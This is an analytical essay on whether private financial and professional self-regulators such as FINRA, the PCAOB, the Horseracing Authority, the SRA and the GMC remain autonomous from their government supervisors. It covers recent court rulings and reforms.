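FINRA was created in 2007 more to end the inconvenience of overlapping regulation than in response to scandal. About 180 firms belonged to both NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so they faced two sets of examiners and sometimes conflicting rules. Exchange ownership had also changed, as Nasdaq had separated from NASD and the New York exchange had become part of a company with shareholders in March 2006. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* notes that leading firms in the market might still influence the exchange's regulators under a for-profit parent.

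In 2004 the SEC set out seven possible reforms, including regulating brokers directly. The industry's main trade association preferred a single private body for brokers, with each exchange continuing to police its own market. The SEC approved a version of that plan, in which NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

In 2007 two private regulators merged to form FINRA, and no power passed to the government. In June 2010 FINRA took over market surveillance for the New York exchange's parent company. This made it responsible for about 80% of the American share market, according to the SEC Historical Society. Peirce reports that a further contract in 2014 would raise its coverage to 99%. The trade association had wanted market surveillance to stay with people who knew each market, but within a few years the exchanges had largely contracted it out to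 FINRA.

### The argument that self-regulation was federalised

Birdthistle and Henderson (2012), in *Becoming the Fifth Branch*, gave the fullest version of the argument. They described financial self-regulatory bodies that were losing their independence, growing distant from their members and gaining agency-like powers to make rules, prosecute and judge. They suggested several causes. More ordinary people had come to invest, and in new ways. Each scandal brought more regulation that nobody later removed. Regulators and the compliance industry also stood to gain from more rules. They thought the trend undesirable but very hard to stop.

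The ratchet fits 1975 and 1996 well. It also fits FINRA's behaviour after the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, when the private body responded to failure by asking for more power. A committee that FINRA appointed to examine its failures recommended that it seek authority over investment advisers, to catch the next Madoff. Peirce found this puzzling, since FINRA already had authority over brokers and Madoff's firm had been registered only as a broker for most of the fraud.

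That example also shows that the argument is ambiguous, because an organisation can resemble a government agency without obeying one. The private regulator came to look more like an agency when it gained compulsory members in 1983 and a near-monopoly in 2007. But FINRA's large staff, thick rule book and power to end careers are weak evidence that the SEC determines its decisions.

The Cato Institute's 2026 version deals more directly with control. Cato uses "federalisation" to mean that the private organisation survives and does much of the daily work, while the government increasingly determines its rules and reviews its decisions. It says the SEC went from keeping the shotgun behind the door to "standing in the room". Cato accepts that some of this was justified, because expulsion from FINRA can end a firm's business. Its evidence is the growth of the SEC's legal powers, especially in 1975.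 It also says the SEC used informal pressure, which would be stronger evidence, but it gives no examples.

Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, called FINRA "not self-regulation after all", but her paper only partly supports the claim that self-regulation turned into government regulation. Brokers had lost control of the organisation that regulated them. In 2014 its board had 13 public governors and ten from the industry, and career regulators were replacing staff with deep experience of the business. However, Peirce argued that the SEC's control over FINRA was limited too, so FINRA was not properly accountable to anyone.

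She writes that FINRA set its own agenda and budget without the SEC's input. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the SEC gave little or no oversight to some of FINRA's operations, including executive pay. Most disciplinary cases ended in settlements, so few reached the SEC on appeal. The commissioners had also delegated most decisions on FINRA's rules to their staff. When the staff planned to reject a rule, the commissioners could take back the decision only if two of them objected in writing within five days.

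The last of these facts shows that commissioners paid little attention to FINRA's rules, but not necessarily that the SEC had little influence over them. FINRA negotiates its drafts with the SEC's staff, and delegation makes the staff more important. A rule that no commissioner discussed could still have changed a good deal before FINRA filed it. The facts about budgets and audits are harder to discount.

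Other critics find the supervision weak. Ryan (2026) writes that the SEC only "nominally" oversees securities self-regulators, which have power like an agency's but far less transparency. Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, likewise described the power of such bodies as vast despite agency oversight. The Heritage Foundation's *The Fifth Branch of Government Needs To Go* (2025) argues that government should do the regulating, which would make little sense if government were already doing it through FINRA. At a congressional hearing in May 2015, by contrast, Republicans pressed FINRA to put more "self" into self-regulation while Democrats defended it, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra's longtime critics become its supporters and vice versa* (2015).

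### What FINRA still does for itself

FINRA's workload is the best evidence that the SEC has not absorbed it. At the end of 2013 FINRA had about 3,400 employees and a budget of nearly $1 billion. The whole SEC, which had many other duties, had roughly 4,000 employees and a budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA brought 1,535 disciplinary actions that year. In 2022, according to Frank-Holzner, it barred 227 people, suspended 328 and referred 663 cases to prosecutors. The SEC can influence how FINRA handles such cases in general, but it could hardly direct each of them.

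FINRA examined more than 1,800 firms on a routine basis in 2012 and carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, a drop of almost half. Membership fell by only about a fifth, from roughly 4,100 firms at the end of 2013 to 3,200. FINRA may have become more lenient, or it may have shifted its effort towards firms that gave it cause for concern. It carried out about 5,100 examinations prompted by such concerns in 2012. The 2025 figure is more than 6,500, but it also includes investigations, so the increase may partly reflect the broader category.

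Brokers' colleagues also keep a direct say in who gets punished, which they wouldn't have at an ordinary agency. In a contested case, as Peirce described the procedure, one professional hearing officer sits with two industry representatives, who can outvote the officer. Appeals go to a council of 14, split equally between the industry and the public. In 1996 the SEC kept the industry majority on hearing panels because it wanted people who understood the market.

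The industry can also influence FINRA through its board. PIABA explains the board's public majority as a check on the risk that FINRA will behave like a cartel. FINRA has reportedly asked the SEC to let it return to an industry majority, which would reverse the best-known change of 1996. If the SEC agrees, it will have given the regulated firms back some of their old control, and the move toward government control will have partly reversed.

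The SEC is meanwhile trying to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the surveillance system that FINRA began working on at the SEC's instruction. That would clearly be federalisation, since a job and its cost would move from private bodies to an agency. The two proposals would have opposite effects, and the SEC makes the final decision on both. Since 1975, the SEC has had the legal power to decide how much self-regulation there will be, and at different times it has enlarged the private body, reformed it and left it alone.

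### The PCAOB, where the SEC chooses the board

The accounting profession lost its self-regulation much more abruptly, when Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. According to *Putting Power Back Into Separation*, a law review article defending the arrangement, Congress wanted the board to be independent of accountants, and put it under the SEC's "plenary" authority so that regulation would be efficient and coherent. Congress let the board pay competitive salaries so that competent people would run it, and gave it a dedicated source of funds to keep it focused on its work. Congress also limited its own opportunities to interfere.

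This design protects the PCAOB from capture by the profession but leaves it little autonomy from the SEC. Peirce used the SEC's control of the PCAOB's budget and membership as her benchmark for close supervision.

The SEC has used its power over the PCAOB's leaders. In June 2021, within two months of getting a new chairman, the SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke. His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after another new SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to resign. Both departures followed a change of party in the White House, which suggests that the PCAOB's chairmanship now changes hands much as a political appointment does, even though the PCAOB is a private corporation.

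The second departure is more instructive because a resignation requires no vote or published reasons. The SEC's power to dismiss a member at will made the request hard to refuse. Neither change proves that the SEC dictated a particular inspection or auditing standard, and a new board may disagree with the old one. But a PCAOB chairman who hopes to finish a five-year term has an obvious reason to learn what the SEC's chairman wants before proposing anything.

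## Does American law require the private body to be subordinate?

American law requires a private body to be subordinate when it exercises the federal government's power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let a private organisation help to regulate an industry, but a government agency must keep control of the decisions. Opponents of FINRA and the Horseracing Authority have sued, arguing that the agencies supervising these bodies have too little control over them. The federal appeals courts that have ruled on the Horseracing Authority agree that its rulemaking is now lawful. They disagree about enforcement, especially about whether an agency has enough control if it can reverse a penalty only after the private body has imposed it.

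### From coal prices to telephone subsidies

The doctrine comes mainly from two cases about the coal industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the larger producers and the miners' representatives set hours and wages for the whole industry. Small producers had to obey terms their competitors had negotiated, and the Court objected that people in the same business often have opposing interests.

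Congress passed a new version of the law, which the Court upheld in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of coal producers could now propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, a Justice Department filing in the horse racing litigation, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) emphasise that the commission ultimately decided the prices.

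The Court returned to the subject in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund that subsidises communications services. It projects the figures the FCC uses to calculate each carrier's contribution. According to Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, the Court found the company "broadly subordinate" because the FCC appointed its board, approved its budget and could review afresh anything the company did. The company made no policy and had to follow the FCC's directions, and its projections had no effect until the FCC accepted them.

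This was a fairly easy case because the company only did arithmetic. The Court didn't have to decide which of these features a private body could lack. FINRA and the Horseracing Authority write rules and punish people, and their supervisors don't appoint their boards, so both sides in the later cases can cite the decision.

### The brokerage that FINRA tried to expel

In 2019 FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, a FINRA panel upheld the main charges in March 2022 and ordered the firm to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued FINRA in federal court that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, which it said had broken the order more than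 35,000 times. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it.

Alpine argued that FINRA was unlawful whether it was private or part of the government. If it was private, Congress had given it government power without enough supervision. If it was part of the government, its hearing officers were federal officers, and nobody had appointed them as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires. Under that clause, the president must appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser ones.

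In July 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, temporarily stopped the expulsion. Judge Justin Walker wrote separately that FINRA's hearing officers closely resembled the SEC's in-house judges, whom the Supreme Court had already classed as federal officers. *FINRA Under Fire*, an account of the litigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that he found that no government authority appointed the hearing officers and that the SEC had no meaningful power to remove them, so the president could not supervise them.

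The court's full decision, in November 2024, was much narrower than Alpine wanted. The majority thought Alpine would probably win on nondelegation, but only because FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Yale Journal on Regulation's *The D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's Wings* explains that the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling can't bring it back. FINRA could continue the proceeding as long as it waited for the SEC's review before expelling Alpine.

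Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding. In 2023 he focused on the president's lack of control over the hearing officers, which matters if they are part of the government. In 2024 he also objected that FINRA used executive power throughout its cases without SEC review, which matters if FINRA is private. Both opinions conflict with the scholarly claim that the SEC has absorbed FINRA, because Walker found too little government control over how FINRA investigates, prosecutes and judges.

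The majority also suggested that FINRA might need closer supervision when it enforces federal law than when it enforces only its own rules, as it was doing against Alpine. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because the SEC approves FINRA's rules and can rewrite them, and every broker has to obey them to stay in business.

On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, which left the narrow ruling in place without endorsing it. The Trump administration had opposed review because the case was still at a preliminary stage, and did not defend FINRA's structure. The same day, FINRA proposed a rule requiring the SEC to review an expulsion before it takes effect. FINRA was offering to give up some of its freedom to protect the rest, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the SEC had asked it to.

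In 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed what remained of Alpine's lawsuit, ruling for FINRA on seven of the eight claims and finding that she lacked jurisdiction over the other. She held that the Appointments Clause did not apply to FINRA because it was private. She also held that FINRA was "subordinate to the SEC", because many of its actions have no legal effect until the SEC approves them. In her view, the government could therefore firmly control a private body without making it part of the government. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows the awkward position of a body like FINRA, which defends its legality by stressing how little it can do without the SEC.

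### Eric Smith and the right to a jury

*Smith v. SEC* left open whether FINRA is subordinate enough, though it looks like another victory for FINRA. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for several states including Kentucky and Ohio, decided the case on 27 March 2026. Eric Smith controlled a brokerage through a holding company and had never registered with FINRA himself. FINRA barred him for life and ordered him to pay more than $130,000 in restitution over false statements to investors. He first argued that FINRA's power was an unlawful delegation, but he withdrew the argument after conceding that FINRA worked as an adjunct to the SEC, so the court never had to rule on it.

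Smith also claimed a right to a jury, but lost because he hadn't raised the point before the SEC. Judge Chad Readler wrote that Smith might otherwise have been entitled to one. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court had required a jury when the SEC seeks penalties for something close to ordinary fraud, and Readler thought similar reasoning might apply to FINRA. Another judge, Rachel Bloomekatz, questioned why the court was discussing the matter when Smith had already lost.

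In a separate opinion, Judge Eric Murphy questioned FINRA's description of itself as the successor to a private club. Nineteenth-century brokers chose to join an exchange and accepted its dispute process. Since 1983, brokers have had to join a registered association or leave the business, so Murphy doubted that joining still counts as consent. Congress may not be able to make people give up a jury as a condition of working. He left the question open, but it bears on any self-regulatory body with compulsory membership, however closely an agency supervises it.

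Two brokerages and their chief executive made most of these arguments in a lawsuit filed in Delaware on 1 April 2026. They allege that, before filing its disciplinary complaint, FINRA told the Nasdaq exchange not to approve share offerings that one of the brokerages was underwriting. They also say that other firms stopped doing business with them soon after the complaint became public. If these allegations are true, SEC review at the end of the disciplinary case would come too late to prevent much of the harm.

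### Two courts and one horse racing statute

A 2022 ruling by the appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas and Louisiana, led Congress to let the FTC rewrite the Horseracing Authority's rules. Before that, when people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both accept that the new power cured the earlier problem.

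The horsemen, who represent owners and trainers, replied that the Authority still writes the rules and the FTC only reacts. Duncan answered that nobody had objected to a private body proposing rules, only to an agency that couldn't second-guess those rules. The Authority's rules are therefore lawful as long as the FTC has the power to rewrite them, even if it never does.

The two courts disagree about enforcement. On 17 December 2025 the Sixth Circuit upheld the Authority's powers, because the FTC can regulate how the Authority investigates and review its penalties afresh. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit declared the enforcement provisions unconstitutional.

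One disagreement is about when review happens. Duncan wrote that by the time the FTC sees a case, private investigators may already have demanded records, searched a barn, brought charges and imposed a fine, which usually takes effect immediately. Many cases never get that far. One woman appealed a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban, then settled, and the FTC's judge closed the case. Duncan compared the Authority to a group of car enthusiasts with radar guns who stop speeding drivers and hand out tickets. The mayor might cancel a ticket later, but most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

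Sauer and colleagues give a milder example, in which the Authority watches a video of a race and penalises a jockey for using the whip too often. An FTC judge can watch the same video and decide the matter afresh, so in practice the Authority has made only a recommendation. This reasoning works for a video if somebody asks for a review, but not for a search, which no later decision can undo.

The government may still win with this example, because the challengers attacked the statute as a whole and so must show that it could never operate lawfully. A single lawful use would defeat that challenge, and courts could then judge the searches one at a time. The Sixth Circuit allowed for such case-by-case challenges, and a horse trainer may have brought one. Minsky (2026), in *Fla. Horse Trainer Asks Court To Toss Doping Sanctions*, reported in October that the trainer had asked a federal court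 to cancel his penalties, arguing in part that the private regulator had exceeded its authority.

The courts also disagree about what the FTC could do with its power to rewrite rules. The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC could use it to limit searches and subpoenas, or even to bring all enforcement under its control. Duncan replied that Congress had divided the work between the FTC and the private bodies, and that an agency can't change a statute by issuing a rule. Duncan argued that Congress said so when it wanted the FTC in charge, as with deceptive horse sales, where the Authority can only recommend action. But the Authority can go to court for an injunction without involving the FTC.

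Duncan's reasoning could also affect the Authority's budget. He accepted Texas's remark that the FTC doesn't approve the budget. The statute doesn't give the FTC that power, but the FTC has approved the budget since 2023 under its own rule. If an agency can't use a rule to take over enforcement that Congress gave to a private body, the Authority could argue that the FTC can't use one to take over its budget either.

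On Duncan's analysis, FINRA looks safer than the Authority, because the SEC can bring its own cases, remove directors and withdraw recognition, and the FTC can't. Duncan said he was expressing no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional. Still, a legislature that wanted to satisfy his court would probably give the supervisor most of these powers.

### What is before the Supreme Court

In May 2026, Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August, the government and the Authority asked it to overturn the Fifth Circuit's decision. Sauer and colleagues want the justices to take the Fifth Circuit case and hold Oklahoma's petition in the meantime. The docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report also lists a petition from Gulf Coast Racing, a racing company, on whether the government must appoint the Authority's directors.

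The government's and the Authority's petitions were still pending when Sauer and colleagues filed their brief in late August 2026. If the Supreme Court declined to hear them, the two circuits would remain in conflict. The Eighth Circuit upheld the statute in 2024 but had to reconsider its ruling after *Consumers' Research*, and it had not issued a new one by June.

The Authority still regulates most of the sport. Mondaq reported that, as of June, Texas tracks outside the national system could not send their race broadcasts to other states for betting, and an injunction protected Louisiana's tracks from enforcement.

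### The president and the supervisor

The nondelegation cases require a private body to answer to an agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court made the agency answer more directly to the president by allowing him to dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Court had upheld the commissioners' statutory protection in 1935, which allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Donald Trump alleged none of these when he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025.

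The decision directly affects the Horseracing Authority, because the FTC supervises it. Its reasoning very probably applies to the SEC and FERC too. Suppose a president dislikes a rule a private body has proposed, but the commissioners think it is sound. Before *Slaughter*, commissioners with fixed terms could approve the rule and expect to keep their jobs. Now the president can replace them with people who will reject it. Usually he won't need to, because commissioners can guess what he wants, just as FINRA can guess what the SEC wants.

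Supporters of *Slaughter* see this as accountability, because voters can remove a president but not FTC commissioners. *Carter Coal* itself arose because private people had power over their competitors without answering to any official. But the doctrine requires the agency to have final authority over the private body, and *Slaughter* gives the president more influence over how the agency uses that authority. Lawmakers can no longer count on an independent commission to insulate the private body from the president.

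An agency that rewrites a private body's rule must still normally publish its reasons, and a court can review them. *Slaughter* also did not give the president power to dismiss FINRA's directors, whom even the SEC can remove only for cause. Thomas's hope that a private board can stay independent therefore depends a good deal on whether the courts continue to treat its directors as private people.

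### Competitors on a state board

Antitrust law can require more of a supervisor than the nondelegation doctrine does. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began whitening teeth for less, dentists complained. The board sent at least 47 official letters telling providers and manufacturers to stop, and the cheaper services disappeared. The FTC accused the board of suppressing competition.

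In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the board's claim to the immunity from antitrust law that states enjoy, although the board was officially a state agency. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has this immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be a competitor, must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance, since an unused power to supervise is not enough.

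The Sixth Circuit upheld the Horseracing Authority largely because of the powers the FTC held over it. Holding similar powers in reserve would not have protected North Carolina's dental board from antitrust liability. A state official would have had to consider whether stopping non-dentists from whitening teeth was good policy. Active supervision therefore leaves a body less practical autonomy than supervision through reserve powers.

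A state can also avoid the problem by taking control of the board away from the competitors. Industry would then see the board as somewhat less autonomous, but officials have less reason to review each decision. This applies to state boards. A private association acting under a state's policy generally needs active supervision too, and having a public-spirited board might not exempt it from that requirement.

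Private bodies under federal supervision get their antitrust protection differently. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court shielded the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC had authority over them and had used it. The commissions were a form of price-fixing that Congress and the SEC were then abolishing, so government supervision does not guarantee that a body serves the public.

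### Private status and government control

A private body may be able to escape Alpine's dilemma because courts use different tests to decide whether it is subordinate and whether it is governmental. For nondelegation, they ask whether an agency controls the body's decisions. To decide whether a corporation is part of the government, they use the test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a free-speech case about the passenger railway Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is governmental if the government created it by a special law, for government purposes, and permanently keeps the right to appoint most of its directors.

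| Body | Who created it? | Who chooses most of the board? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseracing Authority | Private founders, under Delaware law | The Authority | Private, according to the Fifth Circuit |
| FINRA | Private regulators that merged | Member firms and the board | Private, according to Judge Howell |
| PCAOB | Congress | The SEC | Governmental, as both sides agreed in the 2010 case |
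| Amtrak | Congress | The president | Governmental |

A private body can therefore pass both tests if it chooses its own board and lets an agency overrule its decisions. It keeps formal autonomy over its personnel, and perhaps over its finances and what it publishes, but gives up the final say on rules and penalties.

A governmental body, by contrast, must appoint its officers as the Constitution requires and respect constitutional rights, including free speech. Its leaders must also be clearly accountable to the president, which is why the Supreme Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection from dismissal. Classifying a body as governmental may protect the people it regulates, but it makes the body's leaders less independent.

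The Cato Institute thinks the courts make it too easy to choose private status. It argues that anyone with a continuing position and significant power under federal law is an officer, whatever Congress calls the organisation. Otherwise, it says, Congress could hand its powers to a corporation and avoid the Constitution. This concern has some practical basis, because private founders incorporated the Authority shortly before Congress passed the statute recognising it. Duncan replied that the nondelegation doctrine already prevents this kind of evasion, since the government can't give such power to a private body without supervising it.

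If the courts accepted Cato's view and applied it to FINRA, the government might have to appoint FINRA's directors and hearing officers. For lesser officers, the simplest solution would be to let the SEC's commissioners appoint them, as they do at the PCAOB. FINRA would then lose control over its own board, where it now has the most formal autonomy from the SEC.

### Work that needs no supervisor

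Private bodies raise no nondelegation problem when they don't exercise government power. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court confirmed that they may give an agency recommendations as long as the agency makes the decision. A private body can therefore draft a rule, estimate a risk or test a product without the agency controlling how it does the work, but the agency must be free to reject the result. If a statute automatically turned each new private standard into federal law, the private body would be making rules without supervision.

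A voluntary association also has more freedom, because its authority comes from its members' agreement. It can set standards, inspect members who consent and expel those who refuse to comply, provided that an expelled firm can lawfully stay in business. The safety body for American nuclear operators works on roughly this basis, without supervision by any agency. Even in a voluntary association, competitors who agree to exclude a rival can break antitrust law.

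Research and publication generally fall outside the doctrine too. A private body can report that a product is dangerous without an agency's permission, even if the report ruins sales, because the body has not ordered anyone to do anything. Certification is harder to classify. If customers are free to ignore a certificate, it is a private opinion. But if a company needs the certificate to operate, it is in effect a licence, and a government that relies on private certifiers to issue it would need some way to overrule them.

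## What happened to the professions that regulated themselves?

Lawyers and doctors in several countries governed themselves for generations, and legislatures have since taken some of that power away. To judge how much autonomy a professional body has left, it helps to know who names its governing board, who can overrule it, and whether it has openly defied its supervisor and kept its position. American college accreditors certify colleges rather than regulate a profession, but they belong in the comparison because colleges largely run them and the government can withdraw their recognition.

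| Body | Who names the board? | Who can overrule it? | Has it defied the government or its supervisor and survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitors Regulation Authority (England and Wales) | The Authority, under its supervisor's rules | The Legal Services Board and the courts | It refused to apologise for a failure, but accepted later orders |
| General Medical Council (United Kingdom) | The Privy Council, in effect ministers | The courts, and the Privy Council on many rules | It kept using a power that ministers had promised to abolish |
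| Law Society of British Columbia | Mostly lawyers, by election | The legislature and the courts | Yes, it sued the province |
| All China Lawyers Association | Lawyers' delegates, under official guidance | The Ministry of Justice | No known case |
| American college accreditors | Mostly their member colleges | The Education Department can withdraw recognition | Some changed their standards, and one kept to its own timetable |

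### Solicitors in England and Wales

The Law Society used to both represent and regulate solicitors, the lawyers most clients deal with directly. Complaints about poor service piled up, and in 2004 a government-commissioned review by Sir David Clementi recommended separating the two jobs, which the Legal Services Act 2007 did. The Law Society is still the "approved regulator" in law, but it must leave regulation to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). The Legal Services Board (LSB) oversees both, and the Lord Chancellor, who is the justice minister, appoints its members.

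The Legal Services Board (LSB) first used its power of public censure to protect the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) from the profession. *UK Legal Services Board sanctions Solicitors Regulation Authority* (So, 2026) reports that the LSB censured the Law Society in 2018 for breaking the rules on keeping the Law Society and the SRA separate.

Since then the LSB's main dispute has been with the SRA itself. In October 2023 a fast-growing law firm, Axiom Ince, stopped trading with about £60 million of its clients' money missing. An independent review found that the SRA had failed to act on the risks, and the SRA refused in 2024 to apologise, according to Legal Futures' *LSB lays out actions for SRA to avoid another Axiom Ince*. In May 2025 the LSB issued binding directions, its first, as the Law Society Gazette noted. They gave the SRA a year to get better at spotting risky firms and protecting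 client money.

In March 2026 the LSB censured the SRA over the collapse of a second firm, SSB Law, and set performance targets for the regulator. A third firm, PM Law, had collapsed in February, bringing the client money lost at Axiom Ince and PM Law to about £100 million.

The LSB announced further enforcement in September 2026. The Legal Services Board's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* relies on two outside reviews that the SRA had commissioned. Jenner & Block, a law firm, found weaknesses in the handling of PM Law similar to those in the Axiom Ince case, some of which the SRA had known about since 2023. Berkeley Partnership, a consultancy, found that procedures had improved, but did not find enough evidence that clients were safer. The LSB kept its directions in force and planned more targets and more frequent outside checks.

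The case for intervening was strong, since independent reviewers had twice found similar faults and clients had lost a great deal of money. The directions are also a fairly mild form of control. The supervisor uses them to make the SRA do its job, but they concern how it detects risk and don't tell it which solicitors to punish.

The LSB said it was disappointed by the SRA board's leadership, but it has no power to choose the board's members. It can fine the SRA in some circumstances. If lesser measures are inadequate, it can take over the SRA's regulatory work or cancel its status. These last powers are drastic, similar to those the SEC had over brokers' associations before 1975, but the LSB can also issue directions and set targets, milder options that the SEC then lacked.

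The LSB also approves the fees that solicitors pay. It could have used this power to punish the SRA, but in 2026 it approved an application that included more money for regulation, while asking for proof that the money would help clients.

The LSB, as supervisor, and the SRA, as regulator, have recently agreed on rules. On 31 July 2026 the LSB approved a change that requires a law firm to split two compliance jobs that one person could previously hold. Mondaq's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) reports that the Law Society and sole practitioners opposed the change because of the cost to small firms. In October the LSB approved the SRA's guidance on unlimited fines for economic crime, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Services Board approves SRA approach to unlimited fine power* (2026). English solicitors have lost much of their influence over the rules, and the SRA has gained autonomy from them but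 little from the LSB.

Solicitors can still challenge their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), in court. In a case brought by the law firm Carter-Ruck, a High Court judge ruled in 2026 that a statute the SRA had relied on did not let it demand documents covered by legal privilege, which keeps lawyers' advice to clients confidential. He left it to Parliament to decide whether the SRA should have that power.

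### Doctors after Bristol and Shipman

Doctors lost their majority on the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses and disciplines them, after two medical scandals. One was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where babies died after heart surgery at a much higher rate than elsewhere. A public inquiry estimated in July 2001 that 30 to 35 more children under one died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had been raising concerns since about 1990. The GMC disciplined three doctors in 1998, but before that nobody had reliably checked whether surgeons' results were good enough.

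Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 patients. In 1976, before most of the killings, a court convicted him of forging prescriptions to get drugs for himself, and the General Medical Council (GMC) let him keep practising with a warning. Tougher action then might not have prevented the murders, which the police and the system for certifying deaths also missed. But Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the inquiry, examined the GMC's wider record. In her fifth report, published in December 2004, she found that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety, and she linked this to the majority that elected doctors held on its council.

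The GMC's council shrank in 2003 from 104 members to 35, of whom doctors elected 19. Elections ended in 2009, when the council was cut to 24 members, half of them doctors and half lay people. It now has 12, in the same proportions. The GMC runs an open competition for vacancies, the Professional Standards Authority checks the process, and the Privy Council, which in practice means ministers, makes the appointments. Formally, this gives the government more power over the council than the SEC has over FINRA's board.

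The Bristol inquiry also led to the Professional Standards Authority, having recommended a single body to oversee all the health regulators. Parliament created it in 2002 under another name. If the Authority thinks a disciplinary decision is too lenient to protect the public, it can challenge the decision in the High Court, and in 2004 the Court of Appeal held that this power covers acquittals as well as light penalties. The Authority has to persuade a judge in public, whereas the SEC can substitute its own penalty when it reviews one of FINRA's. A doctor whom the tribunal has treated too harshly has to bring their own appeal, because the Authority can use this power only against lenient decisions.

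The GMC kept one of its powers for years after ministers agreed to abolish it. Since 2015 it has had its own right to appeal against decisions by the tribunal that hears its cases. It used this right against Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. The tribunal had suspended her, but in January 2018 the High Court struck her off at the GMC's request. Many doctors were furious. In June the government accepted a review's advice to abolish the GMC's right of appeal, and in August the Court of Appeal restored Bawa-Garba's suspension. The GMC objected to losing the right, and it went on bringing appeals because Parliament did not change the law for years afterwards.

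This is modest evidence of practical autonomy, because ministers may have had other priorities. But it does show that an appointed council can resist a government as well as an elected one might. Doctors seem to have much less control over the council than they once did. In June 2024 their trade union, the British Medical Association, began a legal challenge to how the GMC regulates physician associates, who do some of a doctor's work with less training. The High Court ruled against the union in April 2025.

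### Lawyers in British Columbia

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, the legislature acted without a comparable scandal. The Law Society has regulated the province's lawyers since 1874 and makes most of its rules without outside approval. The Legal Professions Act of 2024 would replace it with one regulator for lawyers, notaries and paralegals. The Law Society sued over the Act. It says it accepts a single regulator but not the planned board.

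The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Law Society of British Columbia v. British Columbia (Attorney General)* (2026) describes both boards in enough detail to compare them.

| | Present board | Board under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers elected by lawyers | 25 | 5 |
| Government members | The attorney general and up to 6 appointees | 3 appointees |
| Others | None | 2 notaries, 2 paralegals, and 5 people chosen by the other directors |
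| Total | Up to 32 | 17 |

Elected lawyers' share of the board would fall from more than three-quarters to under a third. The government's share would also fall slightly, from up to 22% to 18%. Four of the five directors chosen by the board would have to be lawyers, so lawyers would still have a bare majority. The Act would therefore take much more power from the profession's voters than it would give to ministers, at least on the board.

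The provincial cabinet would gain some powers elsewhere, which the Law Society called a sword of Damocles. It could bring new professions under the regulator, set what notaries and paralegals may do, and exempt groups of people from needing a licence to practise law. Cabinet regulations would also override the regulator's rules where the two conflicted.

On 29 April 2026 Chief Justice Ronald Skolrood upheld the Act. He agreed with the Law Society that the independence of the bar is an unwritten principle of the Canadian constitution, and said a legislature could not use its power over lawyers to destroy it. But he held that this independence does not require elected lawyers to hold a majority on the regulator's board. They hold only 12 of the 25 seats on Manitoba's board, and nobody in the case disputed that it acts independently. Quebec's cabinet can change lawyers' rules before approving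 them.

Skolrood was less impressed by the province's reasons. The government had argued that a board elected by lawyers risks capture, but he found no evidence that the Law Society had governed against the public interest. The government also gave no clear rationale for changing the board so much. Neither point made the Act unconstitutional, because in his view the legislature may choose the model, even a poor one. It can therefore lawfully end self-government without first proving that the profession abused it.

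Skolrood answered the worry about cabinet powers by saying that courts presume ministers will use them constitutionally and can strike down a regulation that threatens lawyers' independence. This protects lawyers against open misuse but does little to stop a regulator from complying in advance to avoid annoying the cabinet, because that leaves no decision to challenge. The cabinet could also threaten lawyers with more competition from non-lawyers.

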